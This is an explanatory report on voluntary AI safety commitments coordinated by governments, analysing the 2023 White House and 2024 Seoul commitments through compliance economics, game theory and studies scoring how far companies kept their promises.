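# Government-coordinated safety commitments by AI developers: design, enforceability and credibility

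## How a promise to a government can bind a company

A government-coordinated safety commitment is a public promise by several AI companies. A government, or a body it steers, drafts the promise, brokers it or convenes the companies to make it. Most such commitments concern frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) and cover matters such as testing before release, model security and sharing information about dangerous capabilities. In an early example from 2023, the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

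### Between company policy and law

A developer can also make safety promises on its own. Several publish a safety framework, which states the severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of risk. The company can change this document without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements. A statute is at the other extreme, because a legislature passes it, an agency or court enforces it, and no company can opt out.

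A government-coordinated commitment lies between the two. Several companies share one text, so each knows what its rivals have undertaken. The government knows too, and it can embarrass a company, withhold favours or start drafting a bill. But no legislature has voted on the commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the White House commitments came out of talks between officials and executives, without public deliberation or legislative authorisation.

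Much of the theory of such arrangements comes from environmental policy, where regulators used them long before they were applied to AI. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, define a voluntary agreement as a collaboration in which firms commit to improving the environment and a regulator encourages or supervises their efforts. Kathleen Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, sorts voluntary approaches by the government's role. Firms may act unprompted; they may negotiate commitments with an authority, usually in return for a concession such as a guarantee that it will not impose mandatory standards; or they may join a scheme that the authority has designed. The AI commitments combine the second and third types. Two similar arrangements are co-regulation, in which a law sets the duty and a negotiated code specifies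 how to meet it, and administrative guidance, in which an authority makes a non-binding request to a company that depends on it.

A company's promise to a government can be judged on its design, enforceability and credibility. Design is what the company has promised and how precisely. Enforceability depends on whether someone has both the power and the evidence to penalise a breach. Credibility is how much reason outsiders have to expect the company to keep its word when doing so is against its interests. A promise can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A promise to give a named institute 30 days with every new model is precise, but it is unenforceable if nobody can penalise the company for allowing only three. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" could be written into a contract with heavy penalties and still be useless, because no judge could say when the company had broken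 it. A promise to do what the company was going to do anyway may be entirely credible but add little.

The design of a commitment still limits how enforceable and credible it can be. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and then neither rivals nor officials have a definite breach to respond to.

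### Formal and substantive compliance

Suppose that a company has promised "external testing" of its frontier models. The following two ways of keeping that promise are hypothetical.

Two companies that promise to have outside experts test their models can keep that promise in very different ways. The first finishes a model, sets the launch date and then gives an outside laboratory two days with it. The testers try some prompts and write a short report, which appears after the launch. The second gives the laboratory several weeks with the model while still training and adjusting it. The testers see versions with and without the safeguards and can repeat their tests after each fix, and the company has agreed not to release the model until they are satisfied. Both companies can truthfully write "tested by external experts" in their documentation. The two-day test is formal compliance, which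 means producing the document, office or procedure that a commitment names. The longer arrangement is substantive compliance, which means changing how the company builds, tests, secures or releases its models to reduce the risk. The two-day test costs the company almost nothing, but the longer arrangement may cost a great deal if it delays the launch.

Sociologists of organisations have an explanation for the two-day test that doesn't depend on cynicism. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observe that an organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency to survive, and that society has settled ideas about which departments, programmes and procedures a proper organisation has. They call these ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not they work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains support and resources. But the structures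 are general and the daily work is particular, so the two often conflict, and following the structure to the letter would be slow or expensive. Organisations usually respond with what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the structure on display, let the actual work vary with practical needs, and inspect it only lightly, since close inspection would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan's examples include a bus company that must serve its required routes whether or not there are passengers, and hospitals that "treat, not cure, patients".

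Meyer and Rowan argue that a "logic of confidence and good faith" holds a decoupled organisation together. Insiders and outsiders assume that everybody is doing the job properly and do not check closely. This need not involve fraud, they stress, since people who commit themselves to keeping up appearances often commit themselves to making things work in practice too. The theory therefore implies that the existence of a safety office is weak evidence of what the office does, though it does not imply that every such office is just for show.

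They expect the gap to be widest where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but it is harder to show that a school-leaver was poorly educated. AI safety looks more like education in this respect. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that measuring a system's safety might be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details.

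Vague rules add to the problem. In her 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures", the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without clearly defining it. According to the summary of her argument in *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. A grant summary for her later research, on Grantome, calls the internal legal structures that employers created "symbols of attention to law". Edelman was writing about binding statutes, but a voluntary promise that mentions "external testing" without saying who tests, for how long and with what consequences leaves a company at least as much room to decide what compliance means.

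### When keeping a promise pays

Economists usually treat obedience to a rule as a calculation. In the benchmark model that Heyes (2000) surveys in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a variant of Gary Becker's 1968 model of law-breaking, a firm complies if the cost of complying is no greater than the probability of an inspection multiplied by the fine. Voluntary promises often carry no fine at all, so the calculation needs another term, for what a company loses when customers, staff, investors and officials stop trusting it. A company motivated only by profit then keeps a promise if

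c ≤ q(F + V)

where c is the cost of keeping it, q the chance that somebody detects a breach, F the sanction that follows, and V the future goodwill that exposure would destroy.

Suppose that keeping the promise of external testing would delay a launch, costing the company $30 million. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | q | F | V | q(F + V) | Kept when c = 30? |
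|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50 | 100 | 15 | No |
| Double the fine | 10% | 100 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Double the detection | 20% | 50 | 100 | 30 | Yes, just |
| No fine, triple the detection | 30% | 0 | 100 | 30 | Yes, just |

Doubling the chance of detection raises the company's expected loss by more than doubling the fine does. To get the same result from the fine alone, the government would have to quadruple it to $200 million. This is because q multiplies both the fine, F, and the lost goodwill, so a given percentage increase in detection beats the same percentage increase in the fine whenever there is any goodwill to lose. The advantage shrinks as detection improves. With q already at 90%, perfect detection would add only $15 million to the expected loss, and a larger fine becomes the better tool. It may also be cheaper, since raising a fine costs little and inspectors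 cost a lot. But Heyes notes that fines are limited by statutory maximums, the political difficulty of imposing severe penalties that regulators rarely use, and the firm's own wealth.

Violations are hard to detect, because someone has to inspect the firm and the inspection has to find the violation. Heyes observes that "compliant" usually means only that an agency has not shown a firm to be non-compliant. He cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the pollution sources officially classed as fully compliant with air limits actually were. Firms can also invest in being hard to inspect, for instance by adding clean, redundant sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one. Once he allows for this, Heyes finds that an agency should inspect more thoroughly and less often than simpler models recommend. If this result carries over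 to AI, testing one model for a few weeks would be more useful than testing ten models for two days each.

The goodwill term, V, may also be small. It is large only if the people whose trust the company needs can understand the breach and care about it. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers of AI systems have little information about how safe the systems are, and that much of the harm would fall on third parties who are not customers, both of which would reduce V.

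The cost of the delay, c, also varies. With the table's starting values for detection, fine and goodwill, a company would keep its promise if the delay cost $10 million and break it if the delay cost $30 million. A delay costs a company little when it has a comfortable lead and much more when a rival is a few weeks behind. So if a company kept its promises while competition was light, outsiders can infer rather little about whether it will keep them in a close race.

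### What a signature changes between rivals

How much a company loses by keeping a promise depends partly on whether its competitors keep theirs. Askell and colleagues analyse this with a table of payoffs for two companies, each of which can develop AI responsibly or not. In the version below, the numbers are invented, higher is better, and Company A's payoff comes first.

| | B acts safely | B cuts corners |
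|---|---|---|
| **A acts safely** | 8, 8 | 2, 6 |
| **A cuts corners** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

A does better to act safely if B does (8 against 6), and to cut corners if B does (4 against 2). Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A assigns probability p to B acting safely, A acts safely when 8p + 2(1 − p) is greater than 6p + 4(1 − p), which is when p is above one half. A company that puts the chance at 40% cuts corners, even though it would prefer that both act safely.

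A government can help here without threatening anyone. It can bring the companies together, have them sign the same text on the same day, and publish the result, so that none has to go first. If that raises A's estimate from 40% to 70%, A's best choice changes, and so does B's if it reasons the same way. The signatures give each company a reason to expect what it already hoped for, but they don't change any payoffs.

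If each 6 in the table is changed to a 10, the table describes a race in which a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets far ahead. A then prefers to cut corners whatever B does, because it gets 10 rather than 8 if B is safe and 4 rather than 2 if B is not. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a signature alone doesn't change the outcome. Even a company that intends to cut corners has a reason to sign, because its signature might persuade the rival to be careful, which would raise its own payoff from 4 to 10. A penalty would help. Cutting corners gains A 2 in either column, so any expected penalty above 2 makes safety the better choice. In the incentive condition, this gain of 2 is c and the expected penalty is q(F + V).

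It is hard to say which table describes frontier AI. Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development will produce such a collective action problem and how bad it would be. They say that close competition makes the problem worse, while repeated dealings ease it because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But a rival can retaliate only if it notices the cheating, so this deterrent also depends on q.

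*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can sign a safety pledge and then break it. Two developers compete for a large prize. Acting safely costs money and time, while acting unsafely is faster but risks a disaster in which the unsafe developer loses everything. If the unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the model finds that everybody would be better off with safe development, but unsafe development spreads because it is more profitable. Below that range, taking the risk is better for everybody, and above it, safe development spreads without intervention. Developers can sign a pledge to act safely, refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Either the betrayed rival or an outside institution slows down a signatory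 that cheats, but a developer that openly refused to sign goes unpunished.

In the simulations, pledges backed by sanctions produced more safety inside the zone than punishment alone, without penalising risks worth taking. This is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but it depends on the sanctions and on someone being able to tell who has broken a pledge. The simulated developers also copy whichever strategy has been doing well, and AI companies may not decide that way.

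A legal minimum can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a second company that fine-tunes it. In some cases, a required level of safety leaves both companies better off and the technology safer, because it makes enforceable an agreement that they would have liked to make anyway. But over a range of settings in the same model, a weak minimum makes the product less safe than no rule, because the general-purpose developer cuts its own investment to what the rule requires.

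### How the threat of a law shapes the promise

Companies sign promises that cost them something, and the most common explanation is that they fear a law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gives the standard model, in which a regulator and a polluter bargain over how much the polluter will clean up, both knowing that a legislature may act if they fail to agree. The company accepts any promise that costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is what the law would cost it multiplied by r, the probability that refusal leads to a law.

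An invented example shows how much the size of a company's promise depends on r. Suppose a law would require 40 weeks of external testing a year. Each week would cost the company $2 million under the law, or $80 million a year, but only $1.6 million if the company organised the testing itself, because the law would also prescribe the method. If the company puts the chance of the law at 50%, it will pay up to $40 million to avert it, enough for 25 weeks of testing. If it puts the chance at 10%, it will pay up to $8 million, enough for five weeks. It will volunteer the full 40 weeks only if it puts the chance at 80% or more.

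The government also has a limit, because it should not accept less than it could expect from leaving the matter to the legislature. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides based on Charles Kolstad's textbook of environmental economics, works out both limits for a polluting firm. Suppose that each week of testing is worth $4 million to the public. The law would then yield a net gain of $80 million, or $40 million in expectation if it has an even chance of passing. A voluntary week yields $2.4 million net, so the government should accept no fewer than about 17 weeks, and a deal is possible between that minimum and the company's limit of 25. With a 10% chance of a law, the range runs from a little over three weeks to five. In both cases the deal is better for each side than no deal. A government facing an inactive legislature may be right to accept five weeks, but it would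 be wrong to present them as equivalent to the 40 weeks the law would require. Segerson notes that, under some conditions, such bargaining may lead to low levels of protection.

The model treats the industry as one company. When there are several, each may hope the others will do enough to avert legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study firms that face a tax if the industry misses its target, and find that some firms have reason to take part even though others free-ride. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because the developers who don't take part may be the reckless ones.

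A stronger threat of regulation may also not always produce more voluntary effort. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, consider an industry that acts before any bargaining, hoping to do just enough that campaigners will not bother to push for a law. In their model, when a campaign costs little (0.05 in the model's units, where the law would require 0.5 of abatement), an industry facing a 15% chance that the law will pass volunteers a third of what the law would require. At 50% it volunteers nothing, because satisfying the campaigners would take much more abatement while the law is still far from certain. At 80% it volunteers seven-eighths. The prevailing view is still that voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat, and Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who hold it. But officials who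 raise a weak threat to a moderate one cannot count on getting more voluntary effort.

All of this explains what companies will sign, but not what they will do afterwards. Glachant (2004) accounts for this difference by modelling an agreement that is not legally binding and a polluter that can lobby the legislature threatening to regulate it. In this model, a voluntary agreement never reaches the socially best outcome, though it sometimes does better than the law the lobbied legislature would have passed.

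Threats can also weaken after companies sign. In January 2025, Executive Order 14179 revoked the previous US administration's federal AI safety requirements, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts as a loosening of the outside constraint on AI laboratories. In the model, this means r fell after the companies had signed. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions also raises the possibility that a government may break its own promises.

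One remedy is to tie the threat to performance. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) analyses a policy under which farmers choose how to reduce pollution but face a tax if they miss a goal set in advance. Refusing to sign and failing to deliver then carry the same risk, and the threat becomes part of F. This works only if the government can measure the result. Water quality can be measured, at least in principle, but the government would first have to specify what to measure to assess the safety of a frontier model.

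## The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for the risks of AI. The White House then hosted a further meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. On 21 July Biden announced that these four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Officials had already consulted 20 other governments about the text, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

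On the day the companies signed, the administration said that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The preamble to the commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The prospect of these measures was the kind of threat that Segerson and Miceli model, but nothing in the text tied it to performance, so a company that did nothing after signing faced the same executive order as one that kept every promise.

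In September Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, hosted a second group: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". That October Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which "built on" the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as it prepared to release its Apple Intelligence features.

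When the commitments were announced in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that some of them called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. When Apple signed a year later, experts still doubted the pledges because of their "lack of teeth," according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024).

### What the companies promised

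Red-teaming means trying to make a model do something harmful in order to find its weaknesses before other people do. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report flaws. The table sorts the eight commitments from most to least testable and keeps their original numbers.

| Commitment | Testable? | What an outsider could check | What the wording leaves open |
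|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | Yes | Whether a bounty, contest or prize covers the company's AI systems | How much it pays, and whether the company fixes the flaws |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and uses | Mostly | Whether each significant release has a report with safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial test results | Which results on dangerous capabilities the company may responsibly withhold |
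| 5. Label AI-generated audio and images | Mostly | Whether the label and the tool for detecting it exist and work | When the company must have them ready |
| 1. Red-team models internally and externally | Partly | Whether outside experts took part and which of the listed risks they tested | How long they get, what access they have and what follows from a bad result |
| 2. Share information on risks | Partly | Whether the company has joined a suitable forum | Whether the forum's members tell each other anything |
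| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Only from inside | Who has access, whether a programme detects insider threats, how the company stores the weights | What counts as "appropriately secure" |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Hardly | Whether some such research exists | What "empowering" safety teams or "protecting children" requires |
| 8. Use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges | Hardly | Whether some such project exists | How much support is enough |

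The third commitment ranks low in the table even though its wording is fairly specific. An inspector with access to the company's systems could check whether only the staff who need the weights can reach them, but the commitment gives nobody a right to inspect. Unless an employee discloses a breach or a theft is discovered, the chance of detection (q in the incentive condition) is close to zero.

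The fifth commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after developing a watermark, and it sets no date for developing one. A company could release image generators for years without marking their output and say it was still working on a watermark. The commitment also leaves out AI-generated text.

The scope clause matters more than any of these details. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. On a literal reading, a company whose new model came a close second to a rival's had no duty to red-team it or publish a report. The second group signed a different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. This includes models from companies behind the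 frontier, but it exempts a smaller model released alongside a company's flagship, however dangerous.

The September text also contains new qualifications. Companies must attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they must share information in ways consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. Some of this is sensible, since a company has no need to test an image generator for the ability to copy itself. But each company decides what is relevant and negotiates its own contracts, so it has some control over what the commitments require of it.

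### Scoring the companies

In August 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of whether the companies kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored 16 companies on them.

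For each pair, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis. They supplemented their own reading with automated queries to Perplexity, an AI search service. Two of the four then scored every pair independently, giving a 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what the indicator describes and a 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing.

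The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the others by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Two careful readers of the same documents often could not agree on whether a company had kept its word, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments themselves.

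The indicator for external red-teaming illustrates how the researchers turned documents into scores. The companies had promised a "detailed red-teaming regime", drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. The researchers took this to require a structured exercise devoted to outside testing and a description of what the outside testers did. A bug bounty did not count. Salesforce reported two external exercises but gave too little detail to show that they were structured, so it scored 0. IBM had a third-party company red-team its Granite models but also scored 0 because it gave too little detail. Cohere scored 1 because it had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.

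Cohere had not clearly done more than Salesforce or IBM. The promise was to test every major release, but the challenge took place in 2023 and Command R+, the flagship model that the researchers assigned to Cohere, dates from 2024. Eight of the 16 companies passed on this indicator. Four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) passed solely because of the challenge, so under a stricter reading only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had other evidence.

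### The results

The average score across all 480 pairs was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four indicators (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence.

The average score for red-teaming overall was 35%. Seven companies showed adequate internal testing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests had covered every risk listed in the commitment. They were also the only ones to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

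Companies did worst on securing model weights. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments and controls on access. These three scored 67%, Amazon and Google scored 33%, and nearly all the others scored nothing. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which counts as zero in the lower figure and gets full marks in the higher one because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models.

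Giving companies full marks for promises that do not apply to them has a larger effect on the watermarking scores, which averaged 92%. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because their flagship models do not produce audio or images. Leaving out all cases where a promise did not apply would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

Companies averaged 55% on the very vague commitment on societal risks but 34% on bug bounties, the commitment that outsiders can most easily check. This is partly because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and almost every large company can point to something that counts as protecting children or advancing privacy. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers observe, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents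 the detection of child sexual exploitation. The higher score on societal risks is therefore weak evidence of better conduct.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ a good deal from what they did. A company that scored zero for insider threats may have no programme to counter them, or an excellent one that it does not discuss. The commitments did not require companies to publish anything about their security, but companies did promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures under the first commitment and to report publicly on their models under the sixth. A company that published nothing about red-teaming a model within scope therefore came closer to a breach than one that published nothing about how it protected its model weights.

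Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence, and that complete openness about security could weaken it. They reply that the promises were public and prominent, that the companies have spoken in favour of transparency, and that a company controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. They add that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could reveal more without harm. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scoring is unjust, but the scores still measure disclosure rather than safety.

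A score can also overstate a company's practices, because a company with a large policy staff can document modest practices very well. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, which signed in July but did not belong to the Forum, scored only 37%.

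None of this can show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The researchers did not score signatories' conduct before they signed, or score developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral AI. Their automated search also went back to the beginning of 2023, so some of the evidence may predate the commitments. A better test would compare the change among signatories after July 2023 with the change among similar companies that did not sign. If safety reporting increased by a similar amount in both groups, the commitments would explain little of the increase.

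The study does support the narrower conclusion that, more than a year after all but one of the companies had signed, a careful reader of their publications could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Earlier, less systematic evidence supports a similar conclusion. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of its article, it found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

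The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that trains no models to protect model weights. A set of White House commitments from 2024, on sexual abuse imagery, took this approach and gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations. The researchers also want companies to report publicly on each commitment, for instance six months after signing, and to say whether it led them to change anything.

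These proposals would make breaches easier to detect but would not add a penalty. A company that reported its own failure would risk only a loss of goodwill, and it might prefer a vague report to avoid that loss.

### After the change of administration

Executive Order 14110 had given the commitments some official support. Wang and colleagues class the order as mandatory, unlike the commitments, but it assigned much of the work to federal agencies. By July 2024 the Department of Energy had expanded its facilities for testing models, and the AI Safety Institute had drafted guidelines for developers on evaluating whether people could misuse their models. Such guidelines might eventually have settled what counted as adequate red-teaming. By October, agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

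President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by their own terms the commitments continued. They were separate from the order, and 15 of the 16 companies had made them before it existed. The companies had meant to keep the commitments until regulation replaced them, and revoking the order made such regulation less likely.

It was much less clear who would hold the companies to them. The commitments had never named a monitor. In July 2023 the White House had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but the officials who said so were now out of office. Their successors had little reason to enforce another administration's agreement, and in 2026 they obtained their own, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Consumer-protection law may give regulators some power to act against a company that breaks a public promise, whoever is president, but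 the commitments themselves provided for no sanctions.

This left the checking to outsiders. For example, in early 2025 Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its online transparency hub, apparently without notice, including those on sharing information about risks and on research into bias. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed within about a week, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its commitments.

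Taking down the text was not a breach, since no commitment required a company to display it. Clark's reply also suggests that the company still saw some disadvantage in appearing to abandon its promises. But the Midas Project could see only that a web page had changed. It had no way to find out whether Anthropic, or any other signatory, had changed its testing or information sharing. The 2025 scores don't show this either, because they cover only what companies had disclosed up to three weeks before the administration that requested the promises left office.

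## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The two governments thus asked companies to write most of the promise themselves, whereas the White House had asked companies ten months earlier to sign up to a common list.

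Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. By then DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed domestic commitments that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), closely resemble the Seoul commitments.

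### A promise that each company completes

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens by restating all eight White House commitments, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. xAI and Mistral, which had not signed the American version, therefore made much the same promises. The new commitments are grouped under three "outcomes": companies will manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments.

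Most of the substance is under the first outcome. A company must assess a model's risks throughout the model's life, including before release. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and check how close each model comes to them. It must also describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

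Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and tests during training suggest that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and asks specialists to try to get round both. If the specialists fail, the company can release the model. If they succeed and no further safeguard works, the company has promised not to release the model, and perhaps to stop developing it.

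There was a good case for letting companies set the thresholds. They knew their own systems best, and nobody in 2024 could say with much confidence which test result indicated serious danger. A single threshold might have been wrong for every company, whereas 16 attempts could at least be compared. But the company in the example also decides how hard the specialists try and whether they have succeeded. The text recommends that it take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto.

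Under the text, companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes also "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish the changes and their reasons, but they face no sanction if they don't. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly reports that it asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". That was a weaker threat of regulation than the White House had made when it announced its commitments and an executive order together.

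### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, within days of the deadline, and xAI produced a draft, which it replaced with a full version in August. Nvidia signed only three days before the summit opened and published its framework after the summit.

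Several companies that had gone months without a framework finished one in the same fortnight, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The White House commitments left no similar evidence of an effect, partly because they set no deadline. The Seoul commitments seem to have caused several companies to write and publish a framework, which is formal compliance but still a real effect.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, shows frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories and none from six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu had still not published one in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.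 The promise to publish a framework has no exception for companies whose models are behind. A few of these companies might still argue that they have no frontier models, since the text defines those as matching or exceeding the most advanced.

Counting published documents overstates how well the signatories kept their promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded the original 16 signatories shortly after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every component of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The thresholds were vague at all the companies.

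### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, against nine elements. Seven of these bear most directly on the Seoul promises.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
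| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight of the framework itself | 12 of 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 of 12 | None |

The first three rows cover the main commitments in the Seoul text. Nineteen months after the first companies signed, only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every framework, however, describes how the company may revise it.

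METR's comparison records whether an element is present, so a vague threshold counts the same as a precise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the quality of the same 12 companies' frameworks. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%, without any advance in safety science. The low scores partly reflect a more important problem, which is that the commitments are often so vague that an outsider can't predict what a company will decide or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

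The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the newest grades. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Four indicators concern safety frameworks: how well a company identifies risks, how it analyses them against thresholds, how it responds to those risks, and who in the company is responsible. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the safety framework grades for the seven of these companies that had signed at Seoul.

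| Company | Latest framework | Grade | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | B- | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | C+ | Company leaders, who can overrule the safety advisers; a board committee can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | C | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | April 2026 | C- | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
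| xAI | August 2025 | D | Not defined |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | D- | Not defined |
| Mistral | None | F | Not defined |

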